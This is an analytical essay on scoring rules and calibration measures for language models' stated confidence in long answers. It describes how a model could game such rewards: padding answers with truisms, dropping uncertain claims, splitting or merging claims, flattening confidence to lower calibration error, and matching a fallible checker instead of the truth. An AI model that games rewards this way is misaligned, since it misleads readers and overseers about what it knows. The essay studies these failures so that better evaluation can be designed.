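3. In a long answer, the model decides which claims to make, how many to make and how to divide them up.
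4. Training makes higher-scoring answers more probable.

If all four premises hold, training favors answers full of claims that score well, whether or not anyone wants to read them. The first two premises are mathematical, and the third describes what writing a long answer involves. The fourth is weaker because how far training moves a model depends on where the model started, how long the training lasts and how heavily the reward penalizes drift. Even if the conclusion holds, the model may still be honest, since it could fill an answer with trivial claims and state the right probability for each.

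The incentive to leave out uncertain claims is much stronger than the incentive to be calibrated. Under the Brier score, correcting a confidence from 85% to the true 90% gains 0.0025 points on average, while leaving out a claim that is 60% likely to be true gains 0.24, almost a hundred times as much.

### Silence, truisms and labeled falsehoods

Suppose the model has learned to state accurate confidence in its ten claims about the novelist, which means 80% for five and 40% for the other five. The table compares that answer with some less useful ones.

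| Answer | Brier, sum | Brier, average | 1 point plus Brier, sum | 1 point plus Brier, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten claims | −2.00 | −0.20 | 4.00 | 0.40 |
| Only the five at 80% | −0.80 | −0.16 | 3.20 | 0.64 |
| Ten truisms at 100% | 0 | 0 | 10.00 | 1.00 |
| Ten absurdities at 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 0 | undefined | 0 | undefined |

The plain Brier score ranks an honest, informative answer below an empty one, because every claim the model is unsure of lowers the total. The highest possible total is zero, and a model can reach it by writing nothing, by writing with 100% confidence that a novelist was once a child, or by writing with 0% confidence that she was born on the moon.

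Adding a point for correctness removes the reward for absurdities, as it does for deliberate errors in single answers, but it also makes truisms the highest-scoring claims. This is because an honest model's average reward then rises with its chance of being right. Tan and colleagues require this property so that the model always tries to give its best answer. It works when the question is fixed, since the model can raise its chance of being right only by finding a better answer, but a model that chooses the question can also pick an easier one.

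### Adding up and averaging

With the correctness point included, the designer still has to decide how to combine the scores of the individual claims.

Adding up the claims' scores rewards length. A claim's expected score, p², is positive if the claim has any chance of being true, so every such claim raises the expected total. One claim at 90% has an expected score of 0.81. Ten guesses at 30% have an expected total of 10 × 0.09 = 0.90, which is higher even though seven of them are false on average. Each guess is honestly marked 30%, so software could filter them out, but a person has to read them.

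Some extra guesses are useful. In the clinical note example, a doctor wants to know about conditions B and C as well as A. If the three have probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%, naming A alone scores 0.36 and naming all three scores 0.445. Summing the scores therefore rewards naming the alternatives, but less than it would reward an obvious claim, such as that the patient has a body temperature.

Averaging has the opposite effect. A new claim raises the average only if its p² is above the current average. For the ten claims that average is 0.40, so a new claim has to be at least 63% likely to be true to raise it. Dropping the five claims at 40% raises the average to 0.64, and any further claim then has to be more than 80% likely. Repeating this leaves only the claims with the highest probability, and an answer with one obviously true claim scores as well as an answer with a page of them.

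In LoVeC, the model puts a confidence number from 0 to 10 after each sentence, and in the online version Zhang and colleagues average the score over sentences. In their task description, they state that a false sentence isn't an error in itself if the model gives it low confidence, and their published code follows this closely. If the checker rates every sentence 0 or 10, a truism tagged 10 scores 33.1 points and an obvious falsehood tagged 0 scores 31.6. A sentence that is 90% likely to be true scores about 30.9 on average with its best tag, and one that is 50% likely to be true scores about 27.7 with a tag of 5. An ordinary sentence has to be about 95% likely to be true before it scores higher than an obvious falsehood tagged 0.

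### Splitting, merging and backing off

The number of claims in an answer also depends on where one claim ends and the next begins. Suppose the model is 90% sure that the novelist wrote in Portuguese and, independently, 90% sure that she grew up in Porto. If "and" joins these into one claim, it has an 81% chance of being true and an expected reward of 0.81², or about 0.66. As two separate claims, they have a total expected reward of 2 × 0.9², or 1.62. Splitting a claim in two at least doubles its expected reward when rewards are summed, because each part is at least as likely to be true as the whole.

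Under the plain Brier score, a model can instead lose fewer points by merging claims. If the ten claims are independent and the model joins them into one sentence, the chance that the whole sentence is true is 0.8⁵ × 0.4⁵, or about 0.3%. Stating 0.3% for that sentence loses 0.003 points, compared with 2.00 for the ten separate claims, but the reader learns only that something in the biography is wrong.

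If the checker divides the answer into claims itself, as VeriScore does, the model can't change the number of claims by joining or splitting them with "and", but it can still claim the same thing at several levels of detail. If "born in 1949" is 60% likely, "born in the 1940s" might be 90% likely and "born in the twentieth century" certain. The scores for the three add up to 0.36 + 0.81 + 1 = 2.17, although the last two are useful only to a reader who doubts the first. If the scores are averaged instead, the model does best by keeping only the century. A filter for duplicates would catch a repeated sentence but might well miss these, since the three claims are different.

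### Less precise claims in the reader experiments

The best-known sign of such a retreat is a result that surprised Band and colleagues. Their hedging model got 44.5% of its biographical claims right, compared with 39.9% for the model trained for factuality. They suggest that the hedging model made more claims that were true but less "precise", and the accuracy figure counts such claims as fully correct.

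The biographies of the drug trafficker Griselda Blanco printed in the paper show this difference. The factuality model writes that the FBI put her on its Ten Most Wanted list in 1985. The final version of the hedging model states confidently that she "was arrested multiple times and imprisoned", and adds that it doesn't know the details.

This is weak evidence about scoring rules, however, because the 44.5% comes from before any reinforcement learning, when the model had only learned to imitate summaries of eight sampled paragraphs. The paragraphs will agree that someone went to prison more often than they agree on the year, so a summary of what they share probably tends to be vague. Training with the log score raised accuracy by another 2.3 points, but the published figures don't show how much of that gain came from better knowledge rather than vaguer claims.

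The reward in that training shouldn't have favored vagueness in the one claim it tested. A paragraph that called the book with the apple barrel "a classic adventure story" would leave the reader unable to name *Treasure Island*, and the writer would lose most of the available points. The reward barely depended on the rest of the paragraph, and the model pads there. Band and colleagues print ten randomly chosen paragraphs from the final model, and nine end with a generality described as certain, sure or confident. One offers three possible names for elements that resemble both metals and nonmetals, then ends by expressing certainty that a term for them exists, which was already clear from the request. About four of the factuality model's ten paragraphs on the same topics end similarly, so the habit isn't unique to the model trained to hedge, though it is more common in that model's paragraphs.

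### LoVeC's checks on length and content

The averaged reward in LoVeC gives a model a clearer reason to leave out claims it is unsure of. Zhang and colleagues list informativeness among their secondary rewards, but the code they print contains only a small bonus for accuracy and a penalty for malformed tags, neither of which rewards detail. They therefore checked whether their Llama-3 models' answers had become shorter or less informative on WildHallu, the dataset used for training.

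| Model | Words per answer | Factuality | Semantic diversity | Vocabulary richness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained | 134.3 | 0.72 | 0.569 | 0.573 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 132.3 | 0.73 | 0.537 | 0.574 |
| LoVeC, online | 130.6 | 0.73 | 0.569 | 0.567 |
| LoVeC, preference pairs | 133.5 | 0.74 | 0.540 | 0.534 |

(Semantic diversity measures how much the sentences in an answer differ in meaning, and vocabulary richness is the share of distinct words.)

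Almost nothing changed, though the online version wrote about four fewer words per answer. Zhang and colleagues also read 100 answers from each version and found no systematic repetition, copying of the request or collapse into a template. They conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking, but they call the measures proxies.

Truisms take as many words as other claims, so word counts can't detect them. The factuality column is better evidence, because the share of correct content would rise if the model had switched to safe claims and fall if it had started writing falsehoods tagged 0. The share only rose from 0.72 to 0.73, so the model probably did little of either, unless it did both and the effects cancelled out.

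Zhang and colleagues' other results support this. If the online version had learned to write sentences that are easy to score, its squared error should be lower on its own sentences than on the original model's fixed sentences. It was slightly higher on WildHallu (6.0 against 5.7, multiplied by 100) and on the biographies (10.1 against 8.5), and lower only on PopQA (10.1 against 11.3). The average training reward more than doubled, from 13.9 to 29.8, and the calibration error on fixed sentences fell steeply over the same steps. The model could not choose the fixed sentences, so better tags must account for much of the gain in reward.

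The preference-pair version's vocabulary narrowed the most, even though both answers in each pair contain the same sentences and nothing in its training rewards a change of content. Small shifts of this kind evidently happen for reasons unrelated to the reward, so the four missing words in the online version mean very little.

This shows that a model can be trained on a reward with a badly placed maximum and not get near that maximum. It doesn't show that premise 4 is false. The online training lasted for one pass through the data, changed fewer than 1% of the model's parameters, and penalized drift from the starting model, which already wrote normal paragraphs. A longer run with a weaker penalty could end differently.

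### Rewards for supported claims

Researchers who train models for factuality met the same problem earlier, without any stated confidence. If the reward is the share of claims that a search supports, one safe sentence earns full marks. Luo and colleagues compare their own method with a reward from earlier work by Xilun Chen and colleagues, which has two additions to guard against overly short answers:

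reward = share supported + λ ln(1 + number supported) + μ × relevance

Here λ and μ are weights, and a language model judges how relevant the answer is to the request. Because of the logarithm, each of the first few supported claims is worth much more than the fortieth.

Whether this is enough depends on λ. Six of the ten claims about the novelist are true, so the share is 0.6 and the logarithm is ln 7, or 1.95. If the model keeps only the five claims it was more confident in, four are true, so the share rises to 0.8 and the logarithm falls to 1.61. If relevance stays the same, dropping the other five raises the score unless λ is above about 0.6.

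Luo and colleagues also tested a harsher reward, which is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. In principle, an empty answer would always earn 1 because it contains nothing to contradict. The table shows the share of claims supported, then VeriScore's coverage measure, both as percentages averaged over five benchmarks. Coverage is the number of supported claims divided by a target, capped at 100%.

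| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 60.24, 79.44 | 62.72, 79.89 | 62.90, 67.70 |
| Share, number and relevance | 60.30, 78.04 | 64.94, 81.08 | 63.02, 80.61 |
| No contradiction | 62.68, 76.22 | 63.84, 80.65 | 62.61, 81.02 |
| Calibration-aware, first stage | 70.84, 73.08 | 72.45, 78.84 | 70.42, 78.98 |

Neither reward led to silence. Coverage held up about as well in the third row, where the only safeguard was the usual penalty for drift, as it did in the second row with the safeguards. So these runs don't show that rewarding the number of supported claims kept the answers full.

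The Llama results look more like padding. Coverage rose by 13 points under both rewards, but the share of supported claims did not change, so the model added supported and unsupported claims in about the same proportion as before. Without hedges, a reader cannot tell them apart.

### Calibration-aware generation

Luo and colleagues' own method, published in May 2026, separates choosing claims from writing the answer. The model first reasons privately and labels each step "reliable" or "unreliable". It then writes an answer based on the reliable steps.

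To create training examples, Luo and colleagues used VeriScore to find the share of claims in each step of a model's reasoning that a search supported. They labeled steps above a threshold "reliable". GPT-5 then rewrote the original answer to keep what came from reliable steps, soften or omit what came from unreliable ones, and add nothing. In a check of 1,000 answers, the rewriting raised the average factuality score from 67.8% to 79.8%, and 96% of the rewritten answers contained only material from the original reasoning and answer. Fine-tuning on these examples teaches the model to label and filter in one pass. In a second stage, smaller models learn from a larger one that has already had this training.

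Despite its name, the method filters claims by confidence and doesn't score the confidence. No reward depends on whether a label was right. The fine-tuning loss is a log score for the probability that the model gives each label as text, but the model prints only the label. The labels also stay in the private reasoning. The user gets a shorter answer in which the remaining claims mostly appear without hedges, because GPT-5 is instructed to treat reliable steps as fully correct when rewriting.

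It works well as a filter, raising the share of supported claims by 7 to 11 points in the models in the table, far more than either reward did. The labels contribute to this. On biographies, Qwen3-14B had a VeriScore of 43.5 before training, 48.1 after learning from the filtered answers without labels, and 54.7 after learning from them with labels. When Luo and colleagues flipped labels at random from unreliable to reliable, the answers grew longer, and the reverse made them shorter, so the model uses its labels to decide what to include.

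The loss of content is harder to judge. The final answers were 56% to 63% shorter, while coverage fell by only about 1 point for Qwen3-14B and 6 for Qwen3-8B. The second stage brought the 8B model's coverage back up by almost 4 points. Luo and colleagues call the loss of informativeness minimal. But about 63% of Qwen3-14B's original claims were supported, so removing only the unsupported claims would have shortened its answers by roughly 37%, if claims are of similar length. Its answers shrank by 61% and still contained many unsupported claims. The rest of the cut must have come from connecting prose, tighter wording or supported claims. VeriScore's coverage can't show how much came from each, because it doesn't count supported claims beyond a target number. An answer with twice the target number could lose half of its supported claims without any drop in coverage.

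This is a good trade for someone who wants a short, mostly accurate summary. The doctor with three possible diagnoses would do worse, because the filter removes claims like B and C.

### Asking fixed questions

The most direct remedy is to take the choice of questions away from the writer. If a designer writes the questions in advance and a reader answers them from the text, truisms add nothing to the score unless a question covers them, and splitting a claim in two doesn't create a second question.

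The arithmetic is attractive. Suppose one question is whether the novelist died in Lisbon, and a reader who knew nothing from the text would say r. The true probability is p. If the answer is silent, the reader's average Brier score is −(r − p)² − p(1 − p). If the answer conveys p, the first term disappears. So conveying the claim is worth

(p − r)²

With r = 10% and p = 60%, mentioning Lisbon is worth 0.25 points, even though the model is far from sure. Truisms and absurd falsehoods are worth almost nothing, because r and p are both near 1 for a truism and both near 0 for an absurd falsehood. Denying a popular mistake is worth a lot, as it should be. The model is still penalized for the uncertainty in an honest 60%, as it was under the plain Brier score, but the penalty now applies whether or not it makes the claim, so it can't avoid the penalty by leaving the claim out.

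Band and colleagues have tested a version of this remedy in real training, and their accuracy figures show no sign that the writer avoided the tested question. But they asked only one question per paragraph. With more questions, a writer would have to cover more material, but it could still add filler without penalty, as the nine confident endings suggest, because the reward doesn't account for the reader's time. A writer that could predict the questions would also neglect everything else.

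### Paying for coverage or charging for claims

A scheme that scores the claims themselves can add a bonus for coverage, as the factuality rewards above do. If the bonus depends only on how many claims turn out true, it doesn't change the incentive to state confidence honestly, because the stated confidence doesn't affect the bonus. Multiplying the confidence scores by coverage could distort that incentive, because the multiplier would depend on the outcomes. Luo and colleagues tested a coverage bonus on claims stated without a confidence level, and LoVeC had no coverage bonus, so neither shows how such a bonus works together with a confidence score.

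The scorer can instead subtract a penalty d for each claim. An honest claim then scores p² − d on average, so making it raises the expected score only if p is above √d. This penalty doesn't depend on the stated confidence either.

| Charge per claim | Claim pays above | Ten guesses at 30% | One claim at 90% | One truism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| 0.04 | 20% | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.96 |
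| 0.09 | 30% | 0 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| 0.25 | 50% | −1.60 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| 0.49 | 70% | −4.00 | 0.32 | 0.51 |

A penalty d just above 0.01 is enough to make the single claim score better than the ten guesses. A deliberate falsehood then loses d points, so leaving a claim out is better than getting it wrong on purpose. Raising the weight of the Brier score also sets a minimum confidence for including a claim, but a model that gives up may then lose nothing by writing gibberish.

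The charge has two defects. It discourages the less likely diagnoses along with the idle guesses. At d = 0.09, for example, neither B at 25% nor C at 15% is worth mentioning. It also can't remove truisms without removing every other claim, because truisms still raise the score at any charge below 1.

Band and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues and Luo and colleagues all trained without such a charge. The closest test is of the threshold in calibration-aware generation, which has a similar effect. Luo and colleagues justify the threshold by assuming that a correct step gains u₁ and a wrong one loses u₂, so including a step is worthwhile on average if its probability of being right is above u₂/(u₁ + u₂). They tried thresholds from 0.2 to 0.6 on three benchmarks with two models, and VeriScore was highest at around 0.4 to 0.5. Lower thresholds let in more errors, and higher ones discarded too much.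 A charge of 0.16 to 0.25 would put the cut-off in the same range. This is only a rough guide, because the best value depends on how VeriScore trades errors against coverage. The claims also carried no hedges, and a reader who can see that a claim is only 30% likely needs less protection from it.

### Weighting by importance

Truisms survive a charge because the reward gives all true claims equal weight. If a claim instead has weight w, it earns wp² − d, which is positive when p is above √(d/w). With a charge of 0.25, stating a drug dose with a weight of 4 raises the score when confidence is above 25%, and stating an ordinary claim with a weight of 1 raises it when confidence is above 50%. A claim with a weight below 0.25 lowers the score even at 100% confidence, so the model would lose points for saying that the drug is a medicine.

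The writer still gets the best expected score by stating its true confidence in each claim, as long as the claim's weight depends on neither the stated confidence nor the outcome. The weights are hard to set. A language model could assign them, but the writer would then learn to make claims that the model rates as important, whether or not they matter to the person who asked. If the model gives each half of a split claim the full weight of the original, the writer can also still gain by splitting claims.

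The relevance term in the factuality reward is the nearest thing to an importance weight in these experiments, but it applies to the whole answer, so it doesn't show which sentence added nothing useful. A designer could instead fix a total weight for each topic before the model writes, say 4 for the dose and 1 for the drug's history, and divide it among the answer's claims on that topic. Two halves of a claim would then share one weight, and a third remark about the history would add little to what the first two earned. This requires the designer to decide in advance what a good answer should cover, which is most of the work of writing a fixed list of questions.

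## How a good calibration figure can mislead

Most of the experiments described so far use the expected calibration error (ECE) to evaluate stated confidence. A low ECE is good evidence that readers can take a model's percentages literally, but only on questions like those in the test, and only as far as the checker's labels are right. It also doesn't guarantee that the percentages distinguish one claim from another.

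### An honest model with a worse calibration error

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which an honest forecaster gets a much higher ECE than one who ignores all the evidence. Suppose the true probabilities of many claims are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3, and the honest forecaster knows and states each one exactly. In its strict form, ECE groups claims with exactly the same stated confidence. Almost no two claims here share a confidence, so each group contains one claim, and the share of true claims is either 0 or 1. For a claim stated at 40%, the gap between the confidence and that share is 0.6 if the claim is true and 0.4 if it is false. The gap is at least 1/3 for every claim, however many there are.

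A model that states 50% confidence in every claim puts all the claims in one group, and about half of them are true. Its confidence differs from its accuracy only by chance, and the difference shrinks as the number of claims grows. The table gives the expected figures for 1,000 such claims.

| Stated confidence | ECE, exact values | ECE, ten equal bins | Brier score | AUROC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
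| The true probability of each claim | 0.48 | 0.025 | −0.241 | 0.61 |
| 50% for every claim | 0.013 | 0.013 | −0.250 | 0.50 |
| 52% for every claim | 0.022 | 0.022 | −0.250 | 0.50 |

Evaluators normally use bins, which removes most of the problem. The honest model's claims fall into four of the ten bins, and in each bin the share of true claims differs a little from the expected share by chance. ECE adds up those differences without letting them cancel. The claims of the model that states 50% all fall into one bin, where the differences do cancel. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that, with n claims and m bins, the error is of order √(m/n) for the honest model and 1/√n for the constant one. The last row of the table is the most awkward, because stating 52% gets a lower ECE than the honest model does, even though 52% is the wrong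 probability for these claims as a group.

For any set of forecasts, replacing every stated confidence with the average confidence never raises the strict ECE, whatever the outcomes, because the only gap left is between the average confidence and the overall accuracy. Overstatement in one group then offsets understatement in another. Hartline and colleagues prove the same result for other standard calibration measures too.

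### What a truthful measure is

In *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures*, Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) call a measure truthful if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities gets the lowest expected penalty, or close to it, by reporting them. This is close to the definition of a proper scoring rule. They also want the measure to be complete, meaning the average penalty for correct forecasts shrinks towards zero as forecasts accumulate, and sound, meaning the average penalty for wrong forecasts doesn't.

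The Brier score is truthful and sound but not complete, because a forecaster who says 50% for each flip of a fair coin is exactly right and still loses 0.25 points on every flip. Every strictly proper rule penalizes honest uncertainty like this. A truthful calibration measure would have to penalize honest uncertainty very little and still give forecasters no reason to misreport their beliefs.

Haghtalab and colleagues found that all seven existing calibration measures they examined can reward lying. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, in which 100 fair coin flips are followed by 100 events that certainly won't happen and then 100 that certainly will. An honest forecaster says 50%, then 0%, then 100%. If the coin lands heads 56 times, the honest forecaster's ECE is (100/300) × 0.06, or 0.02. A forecaster who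 has seen the flips can lower this to zero by deliberately saying 50% for 12 of the events that certainly won't happen, because 56 of the 112 events forecast at 50% will then have occurred.

Haghtalab and colleagues propose to remedy this by scoring a random subset of the forecasts and averaging over all possible subsets. The forecaster no longer knows which past deviations will count, so has little to gain from repairing them. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest penalty any strategy could achieve.

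### The 2025 measures and their limits

Hartline and colleagues went further for the case in which the forecaster makes all the forecasts before seeing any outcomes, as a model does when it finishes an answer before the checker reads it. Their averaged two-bin calibration error is perfectly truthful and takes only a few steps to compute:

1. Pick a boundary at random between 0 and 1, and divide the claims into those stated below it and those stated at or above it.
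2. In each bin, add up c − y over the claims and square the total.
3. Add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of claims, and average over all possible boundaries.

For the ten claims about the imaginary novelist, the total of c − y is 0.5 for the five claims at 90% (4.5 minus 4) and 1 for the five at 60% (3 minus 2). A boundary between 60% and 90% separates the two groups, and their squared totals add up to 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Any other boundary leaves all ten claims together, and the squared total is 1.5² = 2.25. The boundary separates the groups 30% of the time, so the average is 1.95, and dividing by 10² gives 0.0195.

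The measure is truthful because its expected value is the sum of two parts. The first is the same calculation with the true probabilities in place of the outcomes, which is zero for an honest model. The second is the sum of p(1 − p) over the claims, divided by the square of the number of claims, where p is a claim's true probability. This second part doesn't depend on what the model states or how the claims are binned. A standard binned error divides each bin's total by the size of the bin, so pooling claims lowers it.

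But removing the reward for a flat forecast does not necessarily reward an informative one. Suppose the true probabilities of the novelist claims are 80% and 40%. On those ten claims, an honest report and a flat 60% both have an expected error of 0.020. If the ten are a random draw from many similar claims, the flat report's expected error is 0.024, so the honest report is better by 0.004. This advantage is the difference between their Brier scores (0.04) divided by the number of claims, so with 1,000 claims it would be only 0.00004.

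The proof also assumes that the outcomes are independent, which is doubtful within one answer. If a model has confused two novelists with the same name, many of its claims will be wrong together. The second part of the expected error then depends on the bins, and a model can lower it by spreading its reports. A sum of Brier scores doesn't have this weakness, because the expected score of each claim depends only on that claim's own probability.

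Another difficulty appears when the model chooses the answer as well as the confidence. Lu and colleagues show that a truthful measure for fixed claims stops being truthful if an evaluator applies it to the model's favorite answer. The part that was beyond the model's control, p(1 − p), now depends on which answer it picks, and it is small for answers that are almost certainly wrong. This is confidence reward hacking again. Their correction adds a small charge for wrong answers. Written for one question, the corrected loss is

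1 − y + (c − y)²

which is exactly 1 minus the RLCR reward that Damani and colleagues use in training. Work on evaluation and work on rewards have arrived at the same formula from different directions.

For forecasts made one after another, Gokul and colleagues prove that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful. On some rare histories, honest forecasts look so badly calibrated that a forecaster can improve the result by lying. The researchers make this incentive tiny by subtracting an allowance for chance from an ordinary calibration measure and adding a small amount of squared error, so even the best available measure for this setting relies on the Brier score to encourage honesty.

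Protecting people who act on forecasts can also conflict with rewarding truthful forecasts. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) study U-calibration, which measures how much worse off the unluckiest decision-maker could be for following the forecasts instead of a fixed base rate. This measure gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty. Qiao and Zhao prove that a complete measure with this kind of guarantee can't be truthful in general, but the conflict largely disappears if the true probabilities contain a little random noise.

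### What to report beside calibration error

ECE is therefore a poor reward. A model can get close to the best possible ECE by assigning every claim a confidence equal to its average accuracy, so training would encourage it to discard information about individual claims. If the model can also choose its answers, it can lower its ECE even more easily. Tan and colleagues' model, for example, gave up on hard questions and got a lower ECE than the model that kept trying. Using a Brier score for each claim takes no extra computation and avoids the first problem.

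ECE is useful for describing a finished model if the evaluator also reports a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the confidence numbers. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model that inflates them all by the same amount keeps the same AUROC. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and GLM-4 families that had a high ECE even though their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well. Their confidence fell towards zero where accuracy was low and jumped to nearly one once accuracy passed a certain level.

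An estimator can do well on both figures and still have a serious flaw. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) simulates an estimator whose confidence depends only on how hard each question is, not on the answer given. It has a perfect ECE, an average squared gap of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83. Yet it gives the same confidence to contradictory answers to the same question. A biography writer could do something similar by learning that claims about an obscure author's language are usually right and claims about birth years often aren't. That knowledge is useful, but it doesn't help a reader decide whether the author was born in 1949 or 1951. Evaluators can test for this by asking for confidence in a true and a false version of the same claim.

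The number of bins can also change the result. Lu and colleagues compared versions of an image classifier saved at different stages of training, using 5 bins and then 2,000. With the ordinary calibration error, changing the number of bins reversed the relationship between calibration and accuracy. With their corrected measures, more accurate classifiers had lower calibration error in both cases. Their guarantees assume that a model is already nearly calibrated, and they warn that language models may not meet this condition after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning, citing OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report.

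Current evidence on commercial models supports that warning. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) scored the stated confidence of 15 leading models with the Brier score. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models with reasonable accuracy did worse than the benchmark's "calibrated-random" baseline.

### Learning to predict the checker

All of these measures take the outcome y as given. In training, y is a checker's verdict, so a proper score rewards the model for predicting the verdict. Suppose true claims pass the check at rate s and false ones at rate f. A claim with true probability p then passes with probability

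ps + (1 − p)f

and this is the confidence with the highest expected score. If s = 0.95, f = 0.20 and p = 0.10, it is 0.095 + 0.18 = 0.275. The model does best by stating 27.5% for a claim that has a 10% chance of being true.

*Rate or Fate?* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning with unreliable checkers, describes a checker by the same two rates and their difference, s − f. The formula can be rewritten as f + (s − f)p, so this difference determines how much the best report changes with the true probability p. When s is 0.95 and f is 0.20, the best report moves by only 7.5 points for every 10 points of true probability. It is too high for claims whose true probability is below 80% and slightly too low for those above 80%. The next table adds two other checkers.

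| True probability (p) | s = 0.95, f = 0.20 | s = 0.60, f = 0.05 | s = 0.95, f = 0.95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.275 | 0.105 | 0.95 |
| 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.325 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.875 | 0.545 | 0.95 |

In every column, calibration would appear perfect if the evaluation used the same checker as training. For example, if half of a model's claims have a 10% probability of being true and the other half have a 90% probability, training with the first checker would lead to stated confidences of 27.5% and 87.5%. The model's ECE against that checker would be zero, but its real error would be 17.5 points on the first half and 2.5 on the second, or 10 points on average.

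The middle checker resembles a search-based one on an obscure subject. Few pages mention the imaginary novelist, so many true claims fail. A model trained with such a checker would learn to state about 55% for claims that are 90% likely to be true. On a subject where a false story is popular, f, the share of false claims that pass, may be high instead. If it is 70%, the model would score best by stating 72.5% for a claim with a 10% chance of being true. It would then state higher confidence in the popular falsehood than in the poorly documented fact, which damages discrimination as well as calibration.

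If the two rates are the same for all claims, anyone who knows them can undo the distortion by calculating p = (c − f)/(s − f). For a stated 27.5%, this gives 0.075/0.75, or 10%. Estimating the rates requires a sample of claims that people have checked carefully, ideally one for each subject. If the model also gets a point for each claim that passes, training favors claims that are likely to get past the checker, whether or not they are true. This affects the content of the answer, so adjusting the percentages afterwards can't fix it.

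### A checker that shares the model's beliefs

The last column of the table shows what can happen when the checker is a copy of the model being trained. If the model firmly believes that the novelist was born in 1949 because a popular website has the wrong date, the copy believes it too and approves the claim about as readily as a true one. For firmly held beliefs, s and f are therefore nearly equal, and the verdict shows only that the belief is firm. A model whose firm beliefs are right 80% of the time would learn to state 95% for all of them, and an evaluation by the same copy would make every percentage look accurate.

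Evidence from outside the model, such as the documents that Zhang and colleagues gave LoVeC's checking copy, reduces this danger for claims that the documents settle. For other claims, the copy probably has to rely on what it learned in training, and these are the claims for which a reader most needs the confidence number.

A different model is a better checker than a copy of the model being tested if it makes different mistakes, but models trained on similar text are likely to share some misconceptions. The safest evaluation compares stated confidence with labels from a source that had no part in training, such as human fact-checkers who look for evidence the model never saw.

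### What trained confidence tracks

Even with correct labels, a model may learn to predict something other than truth. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions about science, medicine and arithmetic. Before each model answered, a small added component (a linear probe) computed its confidence from its internal activations. Training penalized the squared difference between this confidence and the model's accuracy, defined as the probability the model gave to the correct option.

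By the usual standard, the training was a success. Before it, the correlation between the confidence the models stated in words and their accuracy was 0.04, which is practically nothing. Afterwards, the probe's correlation with accuracy was 0.73 on topics held out from training. (The comparison is a little uneven, because the form in which the models gave their confidence changed too.)

Yax and colleagues then compared the trained confidence with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's probabilities are. Consistency is 1 if all the probability is on one option and 0 if the options are equally likely. Consistency and accuracy usually go together in a competent model, but a model that is reliably wrong has high consistency and low accuracy. If it puts 97% on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others, its accuracy is 0.01 and its consistency is about 0.88.

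| Qwen3.5-9B, held-out questions | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic | 0.99 | 0.84 |

On the medical questions, the model's confidence followed consistency more closely than accuracy. It was high on many questions that the model almost always got wrong. Confidence also never fell below 25%, the chance level for four options, although accuracy often did. On arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy almost perfectly. The other models generally showed the same contrast.

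Distance from the training data seems to explain the difference. The held-out medical questions covered new topics, such as ophthalmology. The held-out arithmetic questions were easy multiplications, similar to the easy additions and harder multiplications in the training set. When Yax and colleagues tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the models' confidence followed consistency instead. Across 38,581 test questions, the further a question was from the nearest training questions, the closer their confidence was to consistency rather than accuracy. The models also learned to track consistency early in training, and accuracy only later.

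Yax and colleagues' explanation is that a model can measure its own consistency on any question, so this skill transfers across topics. It can estimate its accuracy on a topic only if it has seen how well it does on that topic. They compare this to the knowledge of an outside observer, who can learn someone's taste in films and still know little about their taste in food.

### Errors that a model makes consistently

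A proper score rewards a model for stating confidence that matches how often its answers are right, regardless of how consistently it gives them. Yax and colleagues' results suggest that a model will learn to do this on subjects like those in its training data, but that elsewhere its confidence will mostly reflect how consistently it answers. The model may be unable to distinguish a false belief from a true one that it holds equally firmly.

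A calibration figure can't reveal which of a model's consistent answers are wrong. Suppose a model gives consistent answers to 1,000 questions on an unfamiliar subject, gets 900 right, and states 90% confidence in every one. Its ECE is zero, but its AUROC is 0.5, which means its confidence is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A reader who checks only claims below 80% will miss all 100 errors. Consistent errors like these may also help explain why RLCR's calibration was so much worse on datasets unlike its training data.

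Two smaller studies give some idea of how common such errors are. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked two models 100 TriviaQA questions and generated three more answers to each. All three extra answers agreed with the mistake in four of one model's nine errors and in two of the other's eight. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 mini on 50 questions from GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, and found a rank correlation of only 0.31 between the consistency of the model's answers and their correctness.

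More encouragingly, Meyer and colleagues found that asking the two models for a percentage gave AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937, much higher than the 0.765 and 0.790 from agreement among the answers. Stated confidence can therefore carry information that agreement does not, at least on easy trivia. Part of the gap may arise because agreement with three extra answers can take only four values, and the figures are rough because there were so few errors. In 100 claims from biographies, which are closer to the long answers at issue here, confidence differed only modestly between supported and contradicted claims.

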